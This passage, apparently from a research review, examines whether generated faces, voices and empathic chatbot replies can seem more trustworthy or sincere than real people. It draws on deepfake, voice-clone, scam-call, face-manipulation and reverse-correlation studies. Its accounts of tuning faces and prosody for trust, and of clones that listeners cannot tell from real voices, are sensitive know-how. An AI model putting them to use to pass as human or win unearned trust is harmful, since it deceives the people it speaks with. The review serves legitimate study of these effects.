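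It is also unclear whether face-swapping reliably weakens emotion. Murphy, Cook and Cuve (2026), in *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes*, trained a program on real videos to classify facial movement as positive, neutral or negative. It correctly classified 59.6% of new real videos but only 51.1% of face-swapped ones, and its accuracy on negative expressions fell from 50% to 25%. These percentages imply small counts, with 28 of 47 real videos and 24 of 47 face-swapped ones classified correctly overall, and six of 12 and three of 12 for negative expressions.

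Murphy and colleagues also trained a program to detect the face-swaps. It was right 72.4% of the time with emotional videos and 55.6% of the time with the others. Emotion may make face-swaps easier to detect, but this difference could also be due to chance.

By contrast, *Do Deepfakes Adequately Display Emotions?* reports that face-swaps had a much higher proportion of emotional frames than the originals. Many of those frames showed emotion in only one of the two versions, so swapping may have introduced errors that the software classified as emotion. Both results could be right if how swapping distorts expressions depends on the method and the performer.

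The evidence on viewers' reactions conflicts too. Kang and Valadez (2025), in *Deepfakes’ Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*, pooled 24 experiments, with 20,685 participants in total, and found that deepfakes heightened emotions. The experiments varied in topic and type of control, so the extra emotion may have come from what the people in the deepfakes said or did. Comparing a face-swap with its own original is a better test of the face's effect, but the result needs repeating with other videos.

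### The missing comparison

No experiment described here had the same people rate felt, posed and generated expressions of the same emotion without knowing which was which. The smile studies compared felt smiles with posed ones, while Becker and Lawrence compared posed expressions with generated ones. Combining these results would not substitute for such an experiment, because the raters, scales and emotions all differed.

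Most of the materials for such an experiment already exist. The *Padova Emotional Dataset of Facial Expressions (PEDFE)* contains both genuine and posed expressions. Researchers could add generated expressions of similar strength and picture quality, and select all three kinds by the same rule. They would need to ask raters whether the person feels the emotion, without mentioning generated faces, because *Deepfake smiles matter less* found that believing a smile is a deepfake weakens its effect. Software could then identify which facial movements influenced the raters. Namba, Nakamura and Watanabe (2022) used this method with 128 videos of happiness and anger in *The spatio-temporal features of perceived-as-genuine and deliberate expressions*.

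If generated expressions are good imitations of posed ones, they should score about the same as posed expressions and lower than felt ones, at least for emotions that people pose badly. But if they are superstimuli, they should score higher than even the most convincing felt expressions. The generator's training would matter, since a generator trained on spontaneous expressions might avoid the posed look. The experiment would also need expressions created entirely by a program, because a deepfake driven by a video of someone truly laughing keeps the movements of a felt emotion, and a high rating for it might be due to the person who laughed.

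## Listening experiments with spontaneous, acted and synthetic voices

Some researchers have compared spontaneous emotion with acted emotion, using only human speakers. Others have compared human voices with generated ones, but mostly in speech with little or no emotion. None of these experiments tested generated emotional speech against spontaneous human emotion, as they would need to do to show that a generated voice can sound more sincere than a sincere person.

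### Radio interviews and re-enactments

Vocal emotion is spontaneous when it arises unprompted in an ordinary situation, and acted when the speaker produces it on request. These terms describe how the sound came about, which may not match what the speaker felt. For example, a widow on the radio may be holding back most of her grief, and an actor may work himself into real tears.

Jürgens, Drolet and colleagues (2013), in *Encoding Conditions Affect Recognition of Vocally Expressed Emotions Across Cultures*, took 80 clips from German radio interviews about events such as the death of a child or a lottery win. To keep the words from giving the emotion away, the researchers had 64 people read the transcripts, then shortened or dropped any passage that pointed to a particular emotion. The remaining fragments were about two seconds long, such as "I have known him for 43 years" from a sad interview.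 Forty-two performers, most of them professional actors, then acted out the same passages from a written description of the situation. They never heard the originals and didn't know which words the researchers would use.

Forty people in each of Germany, Romania and Indonesia listened to the clips, and those outside Germany spoke no German. For each clip they named the emotion and said whether it was authentic or play-acted. They were right about authenticity 58.7% of the time. They called 67.8% of the spontaneous clips authentic, but also 50.4% of the acted ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.45. The Germans scored 62.4%, the Romanians 57.2% and the Indonesians 56.7%, so knowing the language seems to have helped only a little.

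Listeners' tendency to answer "authentic" resembles truth bias, and actors clearly benefit from it. Even so, listeners believed the spontaneous clips more often, so the acted ones were imperfect imitations. This difference is more informative because selection should have favoured the actors, who could repeat a passage as often as they liked and submit their favourite take, while the people on the radio spoke only once. Selection may have helped little because the actors chose between performances of a whole passage, and listeners heard only a fragment of it.

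Listeners named the emotion correctly 40.7% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In all three countries they recognized anger better when it was acted and sadness better when it was spontaneous, with no difference for fear and joy. Perhaps actors exaggerate anger and find sadness hard to produce. But listeners in each country tended to call acted clips angry whatever the intended emotion, so something about acted speech may sound angry. Jürgens and colleagues could not tell which explanation is right.

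### Trained and untrained performers

Jürgens, Grass and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Acting Experience on Emotion Expression and Recognition in Voice*, had 39 people without professional training, mainly students, teachers and office workers, record the same passages. A new group of 128 German listeners then heard equal numbers of clips from the radio, actors and untrained speakers. The researchers also measured how much the pitch of the voice varied within each clip.

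| Speaker | Clips judged authentic | Variation in pitch (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Person on the radio | 72.7% | 23.2 Hz |
| Trained actor | 42.5% | 31.0 Hz |
| Untrained performer | 50.9% | 33.1 Hz |

Untrained performers were more convincing than actors. When the untrained performers acted anger, fear or joy, listeners were no better than chance at identifying the clips as acted. The actors' vowels differed from everyone else's in ways that suggest speech training, so their polished speech may have revealed that they were acting.

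Both groups of performers varied their pitch much more than the people on the radio. In the lens model's terms, pitch variation was a valid cue to acting, at least in these recordings, though it may be a cue to reading aloud, since nobody had to memorise the passages. Listeners seem to have made little use of it, because the untrained performers varied their pitch at least as much as the actors and still passed more often.

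Jürgens and colleagues suggest that melody could explain why acted anger and spontaneous sadness were easier to recognize, since anger usually goes with a lively melody and sadness with a flat one. Melody can only be part of the explanation, because the untrained performers had the liveliest melody of all, but listeners did not recognize their anger reliably better than the anger in the radio recordings.

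### Laughter and crying

In *Pupil dilation reflects the authenticity of received nonverbal vocalizations*, Cosme, Rosa and colleagues (2021) played 72 recordings of laughter and crying to 28 young adults in Lisbon. Six speakers had laughed at videos they found funny and cried while recalling upsetting events, and had also simulated both. Listeners rated each sound on a seven-point scale from genuine to posed. Their ratings fell on the correct side of the scale 63.4% of the time for laughter and 69.3% for crying.

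In *The neural basis of authenticity recognition in laughter and crying*, Kosilo, Costa and colleagues (2021) report ratings from 32 listeners. Acted sounds scored about one point lower than spontaneous ones for authenticity, contagiousness (how much they made the listener want to join in) and arousal (how intense or stirring they seemed). The two papers describe the same experimental session and most of the same listeners, so this isn't an independent confirmation. But the result is clear enough, and it is the opposite of what a superstimulus would produce.

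The listeners' physical responses were less simple. Scalp electrodes recorded a response within a fifth of a second that was stronger for genuine sounds, especially crying, and a slightly later one that was stronger for acted sounds, especially laughter. Pupils widened more for genuine than acted crying, but more for acted than genuine laughter, and their size did not vary with the listeners' ratings of authenticity. Kosilo and colleagues suggest that genuine crying arouses listeners, while acted laughter makes them work out what the other person means by it. If so, a stronger response to an acted sound can reflect puzzlement rather than belief, and an experimenter who measured only pupils might mistake it for a superstimulus.

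### Why speech and laughter might differ

Listeners judged laughter and crying more accurately (66%) than speech (59%), but much of this gap may come from how the researchers calculated the figures. The 2015 speech experiment had two acted clips for every spontaneous one, and half of the acted clips came from untrained performers, who were more convincing than the trained actors. If we count only the spontaneous radio clips and the trained actors' clips, and weight them equally, listeners were right 65.1% of the time. With the untrained performers in place of the actors, the figure is 60.9%.

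The figure for laughter and crying may also be slightly too high. Cosme and colleagues counted ratings of 1 to 3 as one answer and 5 to 7 as the other, and left out the 4s, where a listener couldn't decide. In the speech experiments, listeners had to choose every time.

There are still good reasons to expect a difference. People only partly control real laughter and sobbing, and in these recordings the genuine versions were longer and higher in pitch than the acted ones. In speech, the voice also has to form words, which limits how much emotion it can express. The radio fragments also seem to have been quite weak in emotion, since listeners often failed to name it.

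The performers' instructions differed too. The actors in the speech studies had to imagine the situation and try to feel the emotion, so some of their emotion may have been real. The people who simulated laughter and crying had to avoid feeling anything. The Lisbon listeners also heard the same six speakers repeatedly, which gave them a chance to learn how each one sounded when sincere. Settling this would require recording the same people talking, laughing and crying, with the same instructions for each. If laughter is harder to act, a generator trained on acted recordings would probably produce unconvincing laughter as well.

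### Cloned voices and invented ones

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested whether generated voices can be hyperrealistic, as generated faces can. They took 40 human voices from a research database, each reading one sentence from a passage about rainbows, and compared them with two kinds of generated voice from the company ElevenLabs. The "generic" voices matched the human speakers in sex and accent but belonged to no real person. The clones imitated the 40 speakers, using about four minutes of recordings of each.

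Fifty British listeners heard the human voices mixed with the generic ones, another 50 heard them mixed with the clones, and a third group of 50 heard all three kinds. The first two groups rated trustworthiness before they learned that some of the voices were generated. All three groups then rated how real each voice sounded and judged whether it was human.

| Voices in each experiment | Judged human | Realness (0–100) | Trustworthiness (0–100) |
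|---|---|---|---|
| First: human | 81% | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| First: generic | 41% | 44.7 | 57.9 |
| Second: human | 62% | 57.6 | 57.1 |
| Second: clones | 58% | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| Third: human | 72% | 63.8 | not rated |
| Third: generic | 39% | 47.4 | not rated |
| Third: clones | 70% | 63.0 | not rated |

Listeners judged the clones to be human about as often as the real voices. They could hardly tell the two apart (d′ was 0.10 in the second experiment and 0.13 in the third), but there was no hyperrealism. A few clones sounded more real than the people they imitated, which is to be expected among 40 closely matched pairs when each voice speaks only one sentence and the clone's sentence differs from the original's.

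Listeners took 81% of the human recordings to be human when they heard them beside generic synthetic voices, but only 62% when they heard the same recordings beside cloned voices. The more convincing clones made listeners doubt real people, much as hearing about generated faces made viewers suspect real photographs.

Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and clicks from all the recordings, trimmed silences and used human recordings without stutters or hesitations, reasoning that anyone who wanted to deceive people with a generated voice would tidy it too. But listeners often take breaths and hesitations as signs of a real person, so leaving them out probably made the human voices sound less human. That should have made hyperrealism easier to find, which makes its absence more convincing. However, the experiment compared generated speech with unusually tidy reading rather than with the way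 people talk. The effect of the editing on trust is harder to guess, since a hesitation can sound either sincere or shifty.

### Less real and more trustworthy

The generic voices fooled fewer people than the clones, but they scored 4.1 points higher for trustworthiness than the human voices. The diffusion faces showed the same pattern of lower realism and higher trust.

The difference is small, however. The same human recordings scored 3.3 points higher when other listeners heard them among clones. Lavan and colleagues did not ask about trust in the third experiment, so nobody knows whether the difference would have recurred.

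The human speakers are also a rather weak baseline. They were young adults, 23 years old on average, reading aloud for a database, whereas companies use generic voices like these for advertisements and audiobooks. A professional narrator might well have scored higher than the volunteers too. The generic voices differed from the human ones far more in dominance (58.1 against 40.4) than in trustworthiness, which is at least as consistent with polished delivery as with anything peculiar to generated speech.

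The clones are a better test of whether generation itself makes listeners trust a voice more, because each one copies a speaker in the comparison group. They scored only 1.8 points higher than the real voices, which could be chance. But with 50 listeners, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an advantage as large as the one for the generic voices.

All these listeners heard strangers' voices. Lavan and colleagues cite other recent work in which listeners rated clones as warmer and more competent than real recordings, but only when they did not know the speaker. When they knew the speaker, their ratings depended on how closely the clone resembled the real voice. So a clone that impresses strangers might still put off the speaker's family, whom a fraudster would most want to convince.

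### Impressions that don't become verdicts

Listeners may respond differently to a generated voice even when they don't identify it as generated. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 Americans to mark any part of a recording that sounded artificial. Some recordings were genuine, some wholly generated and some a mixture, all with background noise. The listeners marked only 8.3% of the speech in the wholly generated clips, yet they rated those clips as more mechanical and less expressive than the genuine ones, and lower on every other quality.

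Erscoi and Kinnunen describe detection of the wholly generated clips as below chance, which understates how well listeners did. Leaving a clip unmarked was the easy option, and listeners marked only 3.6% of the genuine speech. Treating each marked stretch as a judgement of "generated" gives a d′ of about 0.41, so listeners had some ability to tell generated speech from genuine speech but were reluctant to mark it. In the mixed clips they marked 29.3% of the generated speech, presumably because they could compare it with a real voice in the same clip.

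The generated speech in this experiment sounded worse than the genuine speech, while Lavan's clones sounded about as real as the real thing. The choice of generator may explain this contrast with Lavan's result, since most of the programs here were free and open-source. Either way, the result suggests that generated speech can go undetected without being equivalent to genuine speech. Telling listeners that a clip came from a verified source made no reliable difference to their accuracy or their ratings.

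### Scam calls

A fraudster may need only a generated voice that listeners cannot tell from a human one. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 clips of scam calls to 22 Americans. Half of the clips were generated, and two men read the other half. Listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, which the paper reports as significantly worse than guessing.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because listeners could also answer "uncertain", and the researchers counted this as a mistake. Someone who answered "uncertain" for a quarter of the clips and tossed a coin for the rest would score 37.5% on average. The d′ was about zero, which also suggests guessing rather than a systematic error.

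The results for single clips look more like hyperrealism. "Human" was the most common answer for six of the eight generated clips but for only two of the eight human ones, with one tie. However, the human clips came from just two men, so if either read woodenly, several clips would sound less human. Both men also read a script in a tone the researchers had requested, which makes their speech acted and as weak a baseline as the posed photographs of anger and disgust.

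In explaining their answers, listeners said that pauses, filler words, audible breaths and expressive delivery sounded human, and that a monotonous or flawless voice sounded generated. For these reasons, they often judged expressive generated clips to be human and flat human clips to be generated. Bhatti and colleagues emphasize this pattern, but the results for individual clips only partly support it. The most common answer was "human" for all four urgent generated clips and "generated" for three of the four calm human ones. However, the generated clip most often judged human (by 72.7% of listeners) was calm, and the human clip most often judged generated (by 68.2%) was urgent.

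If listeners do take liveliness as a sign of a real person, they may wrongly doubt people with real feelings, whose speech was flatter than acted speech in the radio recordings. A lively generated voice could then seem more genuine than someone who was truly upset. The German listeners believed the flatter radio voices more often than the livelier performers, but they were judging whether a person was acting, whereas the scam-call listeners were judging whether the voice belonged to a person. Bhatti and colleagues did not ask whether anyone would have believed the caller. To test whether liveliness increases trust, researchers would have to vary it in a single voice, as some have done to learn which speech melodies sound honest.

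### Average voices and familiar ones

If people trust whatever is closest to the average, as the prototype account holds, they should trust average voices. Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, tested this with real German speakers. They used a program that turns a recording into a "voiceprint", a list of 256 numbers that captures what is distinctive about the speaker. For two voiceprints a and b,

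similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

where the length of a voiceprint is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the two voiceprints have the same proportions, and lower the more they differ. A voice is typical if its average similarity to all the others is high.

Ninety-eight listeners rated 100 male voices, from very unusual to very typical, for likeability and trustworthiness. Typicality had no effect on likeability. A curve fitted the trust ratings better than a straight line did, but Jaggy and colleagues conclude that average voices had no advantage on either scale.

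This counts against the prototype account, at least for voices, though not decisively. The program's similarity scores matched listeners' judgements only loosely. In two earlier experiments, their typical correlation with one person's judgements was 0.37 and 0.23. Listeners were not very consistent either. When they rated the same pairs of voices twice, their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.57. A voice at the centre of the program's range might therefore not sound average to anyone. The voices also all belonged to real people, whereas a generated voice could perhaps be more average than any real one. Measuring the voiceprints of Lavan's generic voices would show whether they are unusually close to the centre. If they aren't, averageness can't be the reason for their higher trust ratings.

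Jaggy and colleagues found that listeners rated a voice as more likeable and trustworthy when the program scored it as similar to their own. The listeners probably weren't aware of the resemblance, because in another of the experiments people's judgements of how much a voice resembled their own correlated only weakly with the program's scores, typically at 0.11.

Similarity to the listener's own voice would increase trust in a different way from exaggeration or averageness, because the most effective voice would differ for each listener. An honest stranger has only one voice, which will resemble some listeners' voices more than others. Software that can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech could in principle make its output sound more like whoever is listening. Jaggy and colleagues used only human recordings, so they did not test whether a generated voice would gain trust this way.

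## Experiments that strengthen a trust cue step by step

Strengthening a single cue in equal steps tests the superstimulus claim more directly than comparing averages does. Researchers can see whether trust keeps rising, levels off or falls once the cue is stronger than in any real person. This requires knowing where the cue's natural range ends.

### Adjustable faces

To make a face look more trustworthy step by step, researchers need to know which features make it look that way. Oosterhof and Todorov (2008), in *The functional basis of face evaluation*, identified these features from ratings rather than choosing them in advance.

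The researchers began with photographs of 66 people with neutral expressions. Students wrote down whatever came to mind about each face, and 14 traits covered 68% of what they wrote. Other students then rated the faces on these traits. Most of the ratings rose and fell together, so a single dimension, running from a bad impression to a good one, accounted for 63% of the variation. Trustworthiness ratings correlated 0.92 with this dimension even when the researchers left them out of its calculation. A face that looks trustworthy is therefore mostly one that makes a good general impression.

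Next they used a program, built from laser scans of real heads, that describes the shape of a face with 50 numbers. After 29 students had rated 300 random faces, the researchers calculated which combination of changes to those numbers altered perceived trustworthiness most effectively. If w is that combination, they could adjust any face with

new face = old face + β × w

where β sets how far to push it. A positive β makes the face look more trustworthy and a negative one less.

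The researchers moved 20 new faces to seven positions along this dimension, from 4.5 standard deviations below the average to 4.5 above. If faces follow a bell curve on it, about one in 15 lies beyond +1.5, one in 740 beyond +3 and one in 290,000 beyond +4.5. So the +4.5 step was a serious attempt to go beyond the natural range, at least as the program represents it.

Seventeen students rated the faces. Perceived trustworthiness rose along the dimension, but the same physical change made less difference at the trustworthy end than at the untrustworthy end. From +3 to +4.5, the ratings fell slightly. The upper limit of the nine-point scale could explain why ratings levelled off, but not why they fell. With so few raters, the fall might be due to chance, but the flattening recurred when Oosterhof and Todorov built a second model from ratings of 200 other faces.

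They built a model of dominance in the same way, and ratings of dominance rose in a straight line up to +4.5. The method therefore produced the pattern expected of a superstimulus for dominance, but not for trust. Princeton University's *Whom do we fear or trust?* (2008) said the program could build "the most trustworthy or dominant faces possible", but the most trustworthy face was not the most exaggerated one.

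The extreme faces also seemed to show emotion, although every face started out neutral. Nineteen adults recruited in a shopping mall tended to see the faces at +4 and +8 as happy and those at −8 as angry. Oosterhof and Todorov conclude that people judge character from features that merely resemble an expression, such as a mouth that turns up slightly at rest. A fair natural maximum would therefore have to include smiling real people, but the experiment used no real faces.

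The flattening may not reflect a general limit on trust, because the researchers found their direction using ordinary faces and extended it in a straight line. Changing the faces in a different way might have kept raising trust beyond that point, just as the gull chicks responded to white stripes but not to a longer bill.

### The same method with realistic photographs

Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, built a similar control for faces that look like photographs. They used StyleGAN2, which represents each face as 512 numbers. More than 4,000 people rated about 1,000 generated faces on 34 attributes, producing over a million ratings. For each attribute, the researchers then found the weights that best predicted the average rating:

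rating = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂

Here the z's are the numbers that describe the face. Adding a multiple of the trust weights to them makes the generator produce much the same person, but looking more trustworthy. The changes affect gaze, smile, face shape and how feminine the face appears. The method also works on a photograph of a real person, once the researchers have converted it into these numbers.

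Perceived attributes tend to overlap, but the model can separate them. If s is the direction for trust and t the direction for attractiveness, then

s − t × (s · t) / (t · t)

is a direction that changes trust while leaving predicted attractiveness alone. For example, if s were three units of smile and four of face shape, and t were smile alone, the formula would leave only the four units of face shape. Peterson and colleagues used it to change how smart a face looked without changing how trustworthy it looked. With attractiveness in its place, it could settle whether people trust generated faces more only because they are better looking.

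To check the model, the researchers ran 20 experiments with about 1,000 new participants. In each, they set 50 faces to three levels of one attribute: the average and half a standard deviation either side of it. Ratings of trustworthiness rose with each step, for both generated faces and photographs of real people. The experiments show that the control works, but not what happens at its highest settings, because about three faces in ten naturally lie beyond the highest level tested. The generator could probably go much further, since it can draw realistic people who are fatter or thinner than any in the rated set.

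Maximizing perceived trustworthiness may also be the wrong way to get people to believe a false statement. In the lie-detection studies, being judged honest was linked most strongly to seeming competent. In Peterson's ratings, looking smart was almost unrelated to looking trustworthy, with a correlation of 0.02. Earlier studies had found a strong positive link, so the low correlation may be due to the set of faces, which included children. If it is also that low for adult faces, making a face look more trustworthy would not make it look more competent.

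Averages can also hide a superstimulus. *Face evaluation*, a later review of these methods, points out that complex judgements depend heavily on who is judging, and therefore recommends building a model for each person. If one rater's trust peaks at +1 and another's at +5, their average will flatten out between the two, even though the second rater most trusts a face that hardly exists in nature.

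### Where the eyes point

A 2026 study varied one cue, the direction of the eyes, and measured perceived authenticity instead of trust. According to Petrova (2026), in *How eye contact shapes the believability of computer-generated faces*, Julia Haile of the University of Western Australia and her colleagues used animation software to create ten lifelike adults showing anger, fear, happiness and sadness. They turned the eyes away from the viewer in regular steps, sideways for anger and fear and downward for happiness and sadness. The 150 raters judged how believable each emotion was. The researchers told them to ignore how strong the emotion was, and corrected for perceived strength in the analysis.

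Happy faces became less believable with each step the gaze moved down, while sad faces became more believable and scored highest when the eyes pointed furthest down. Anger was most believable with direct eye contact, and fear hardly changed. In a second experiment with 64 people, sad faces that looked sideways seemed less authentic than those that looked straight ahead, so the benefit came from the downward gaze rather than the lack of eye contact alone.

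For sadness, the response was still rising at the last step, which is the pattern of interest. But real people can look down too, and the study included no real faces, so it doesn't show that an avatar can look sadder than a grieving person. For happiness, the best setting was direct eye contact, which nobody can exaggerate. The researchers also deliberately chose imperfect expressions to leave room for ratings to rise or fall, so the most believable faces in the study are not the most believable they could have made.

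### Reverse correlation

With voices, researchers have used a method called reverse correlation to find out what listeners respond to. Ponsot, Burred and colleagues (2018), in *Cracking the social code of speech prosody using reverse correlation*, applied it to the French greeting "bonjour". They took a recording of the word and flattened its pitch to a monotone. Then they raised or lowered the pitch at random at six points, creating thousands of versions with different melodies. Listeners heard two versions at a time and chose the one that sounded more trustworthy. After hundreds of pairs, the researchers calculated, for each point in the word,

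pattern = average pitch of the chosen versions − average pitch of the rejected versions

Pitch differences are measured in cents, with 100 cents to a semitone, the distance between neighbouring piano keys. If the chosen versions average 15 cents above the monotone at the end of the word and the rejected ones average 15 cents below, the pattern there is 30 cents. If a listener ignores the start of the word, the chosen and rejected versions have the same average there, and the pattern is zero.

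Reverse correlation therefore measures cue use, even for cues that nobody thought to ask about, but not cue validity. In a trial run, Ponsot and colleagues asked five people which version of "vraiment" ("really") sounded more like a question, and the resulting pattern showed the expected rise in pitch at the end. But *CLEESE*, which describes the voice-changing software they used, cites an analysis of 216 real questions in which yes-or-no questions most often ended with a fall.

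When 23 listeners judged the trustworthiness of speakers saying "bonjour", they associated it with a quick rise in pitch on the second syllable. A separate group associated dominance with a gradual fall in pitch across the whole word. Both patterns were much the same for male and female speakers and listeners.

The researchers then imposed the patterns on new recordings, with pitch changes of up to about 250 cents, compared with a maximum of about 150 cents in the first experiment's random changes. An ordinary greeting can easily cover a wider range. The dominance pattern made the new voices sound more dominant, even with other words. The trust pattern raised trust ratings of new "bonjours" only slightly, and the increase could have been chance, but turning the pattern upside down reliably lowered them. With other words, the trust pattern had no clear effect in either direction.

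In the first experiment, voices with a slightly higher average pitch sounded slightly more trustworthy, but in the second, much higher voices sounded less trustworthy. This hints that raising the pitch makes a voice seem more trustworthy only up to a point, which is a more accurate description than Ponsot and colleagues' suggestion that a voice can be "too trustworthy".

### Honest speech at three strengths

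Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, used the same method to study how people judge a speaker's certainty and honesty. Twenty French speakers heard 880 pairs of made-up words in each of two sessions a week apart. In one session they chose the voice that sounded more certain, and in the other the voice that seemed to be lying. The software varied loudness and speed as well as pitch. Voices that sounded certain had almost the same pattern as voices that sounded honest, and this pattern differs from that of the trustworthy greeting.

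| Feature | Trustworthy "bonjour" | Honest-sounding made-up word |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch towards the end | rises | falls |
| Average pitch | slightly higher helps, much higher hurts | no clear effect |
| Loudness | not varied | louder early in the word |
| Speed | not varied | faster, though the overall effect was borderline |

A rising pitch may sound friendly in a greeting but doubtful in a claim. The studies also used different words, which may explain part of the contrast. But if the contrast comes only from the judgement listeners were making, no single melody can be a superstimulus for trust in general, and a voice tuned to make a good first impression could be less convincing when it states a fact.

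Goupil and colleagues then imposed the patterns on words at three strengths. They told 20 new listeners that the speakers had answered questions of varying difficulty, and asked how certain each speaker was. They told another 20 that the speakers had played a poker game that involved bluffing, and asked whether each speaker was lying.

Ratings of certainty changed steadily with the strength of the pattern, but ratings of honesty did not. The gap in honesty ratings between honest-sounding and doubtful voices was 0.83 standard deviations at the middle strength and 0.54 at the highest. That drop might be chance in a group of 20, but the individual results show that listeners interpreted the voices differently. Eight thought the doubtful voices were lying, as expected. Seven thought the confident voices were lying, presumably because they expected bluffers to sound sure of themselves. The other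 five showed no clear preference.

A confident tone strongly affected honesty judgements, making some people judge the speaker more honest and others less. A more confident tone would probably increase trust in the first group and reduce it in the second. This is a problem for any superstimulus aimed at judges who expect deception, because they may treat a strong sign of honesty as evidence of deception.

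The researchers had chosen their original changes in pitch, loudness and speed to cover the range of ordinary speech, and they limited the strongest version to that range so that the voices would still sound natural. Perceived certainty therefore rose steadily within the range of real speakers, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen beyond it.

In a separate memory test, 40 people heard lists of made-up words and later picked out the ones they had heard. They remembered words spoken in a doubtful or dishonest tone slightly better than words spoken confidently, with a d′ of 1.80 compared with 1.68. The listeners didn't know that the tone mattered, so signs of unreliability seem to attract attention by themselves.

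This fits the results for faces and for "bonjour", where trust was easier to reduce than to increase. A generator may therefore raise trust more by leaving out cues that arouse suspicion than by exaggerating cues that earn trust. This advantage ends once no suspicious cues are left to remove, at a level of trust that some real people already reach.

### Text selected for a human tone

Jakesch and colleagues applied a similar idea to writing in their profile experiments. They started with about 180 features of the profiles, reduced them to 15 and used readers' verdicts to learn which ones made a profile seem human. Some of those features also concern warmth. About a quarter of readers' explanations for their verdicts mentioned tone, and readers tended to associate warm, genuine language with a human writer.

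However, the researchers tested only one level of selection, the fifth of generated profiles with the highest predicted humanness. Readers judged these to be human more often than a random sample of real profiles, and the rate was highest for freelancing profiles, at 71%. With only one level tested, it is unclear whether stricter selection would have raised the rate further. A step-by-step experiment would sort both real and generated profiles by predicted humanness and compare them at every level.

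Readers answered on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted "not sure" as suspicion, along with the two answers that favoured a machine. Selection may therefore have worked partly by moving readers from "not sure" to thinking a person wrote the text, rather than by changing the minds of those who suspected a machine. For the main experiments, an analysis of the full scale gave similar results. Readers were judging whether a person or a machine wrote the text, not how much they trusted it.

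### Images evolved for single brain cells

The clearest case of a generated item drawing a stronger response than natural ones comes from a study of cells in the visual cortex of monkeys. In *Evolving Super Stimuli for Real Neurons Using Deep Generative Networks*, Ponce and colleagues (2019) used a generative network to produce a batch of images and measured how strongly a cell responded to each. A program then combined and varied the most effective images to make the next batch. After many rounds, the cell responded more strongly to the generated images than to the natural pictures the researchers used for comparison.

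This loop avoids the main weakness of the adjustable faces. Oosterhof and Todorov followed a straight line based on ratings of ordinary faces, while Ponce and colleagues measured the response again in every round and could change direction whenever that worked better. They also compared their results with effective natural images, not just average ones, though some picture they never showed might have done better.

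The study shows that a generator can find superstimuli for one part of a visual system, but it leaves open whether they exist for trust. It measured cell activity in monkeys that weren't deciding whether to believe anyone. People can also become suspicious of a cue that is too strong, as some of Goupil's listeners did with the confident voices, and a single cell's response can't include that suspicion.

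Researchers could run the same loop with people, using Peterson's model to generate faces and keeping those that raters trusted most in each round. Because ratings are noisy, some faces would be selected by luck, so people who took no part in the selection would need to rate the final faces. Researchers would also need to select the most trusted real faces in the same way, through repeated rounds of rating thousands of photographs. If new raters still trusted the selected generated faces more than the real ones, and also entrusted more money to partners with those generated faces, that would be much better evidence of a superstimulus for trust than any of these experiments has produced.

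## Blind ratings of sympathy and humanness in text

Most people who encounter a language model's emotional displays do so in writing, as a few lines of sympathy in reply to something they typed. In blind comparisons, readers usually rate such replies as more compassionate than human ones, a more consistent result than any found with faces or voices. But in most of these studies readers rated how caring a reply was, and in very few did they judge whether the writer seemed to mean it.

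### Doctors, crisis responders and chatbots

The best-known early result comes from medicine. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer the public, and put them to ChatGPT. Health professionals compared each physician's reply with the chatbot's without knowing which was which. They preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. On a five-point scale for empathy, they rated the chatbot's replies 3.65 on average and the physicians' 2.15.

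The human baseline was weak because the physicians were volunteers answering strangers, and their replies averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for the chatbot's. The evaluators also co-wrote the paper, so they knew what the study was testing.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, repeated the comparison with 65 of the questions and 1,454 members of the public, who imagined they were the patient. Each person read one reply, labelled as a physician's or a chatbot's, and about half of the labels were false. The chatbot's replies scored higher for empathy under either label, averaging 3.25 overall against 2.60 for the physicians' replies.

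Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, compared GPT-4 with stronger human writers. They wrote ten short accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies from GPT-4 and from people. For the first experiment, ten online workers wrote replies, and the researchers kept those of the five whom lab members ranked as most compassionate. For the third, the writers were five trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. The researchers used every reply GPT-4 produced, so selection can't explain its advantage. The 126 raters in the third experiment who didn't know the sources rated the generated replies 0.83 points higher for compassion on a five-point scale.

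However, crisis-line volunteers train for telephone calls, not for writing, and raters found their replies no more compassionate than those of the selected online workers. Similarly, when 431 people rated replies to accounts of verbal harassment in *Empathy on Demand* (2026), mental health professionals and untrained people scored about the same for taking the other person's perspective. GPT-4o scored higher than both. Professional training evidently does little to raise ratings of a single written reply.

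*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) also compares three models with paid writers who had a background in psychology, using their replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. There are also two meta-analyses of medical studies, *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) and *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026).

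| Source | Human writers | Raters | Advantage of generated replies (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | Physicians on Reddit | Health professionals, three per reply | 1.91 |
| Ruben and colleagues | The same physicians | 1,454 members of the public | 0.56 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, first experiment | Best five of ten online workers | 54 online participants | 0.73 |
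| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, third experiment, blind group | Five crisis-line volunteers | 126 online participants | about 1.3 |
| Gueorguieva and colleagues | Paid writers with a psychology background | Independent raters | 0.37 to 0.45 |
| *Empathy on Demand* | Mental health professionals | 431 participants | 0.53 |
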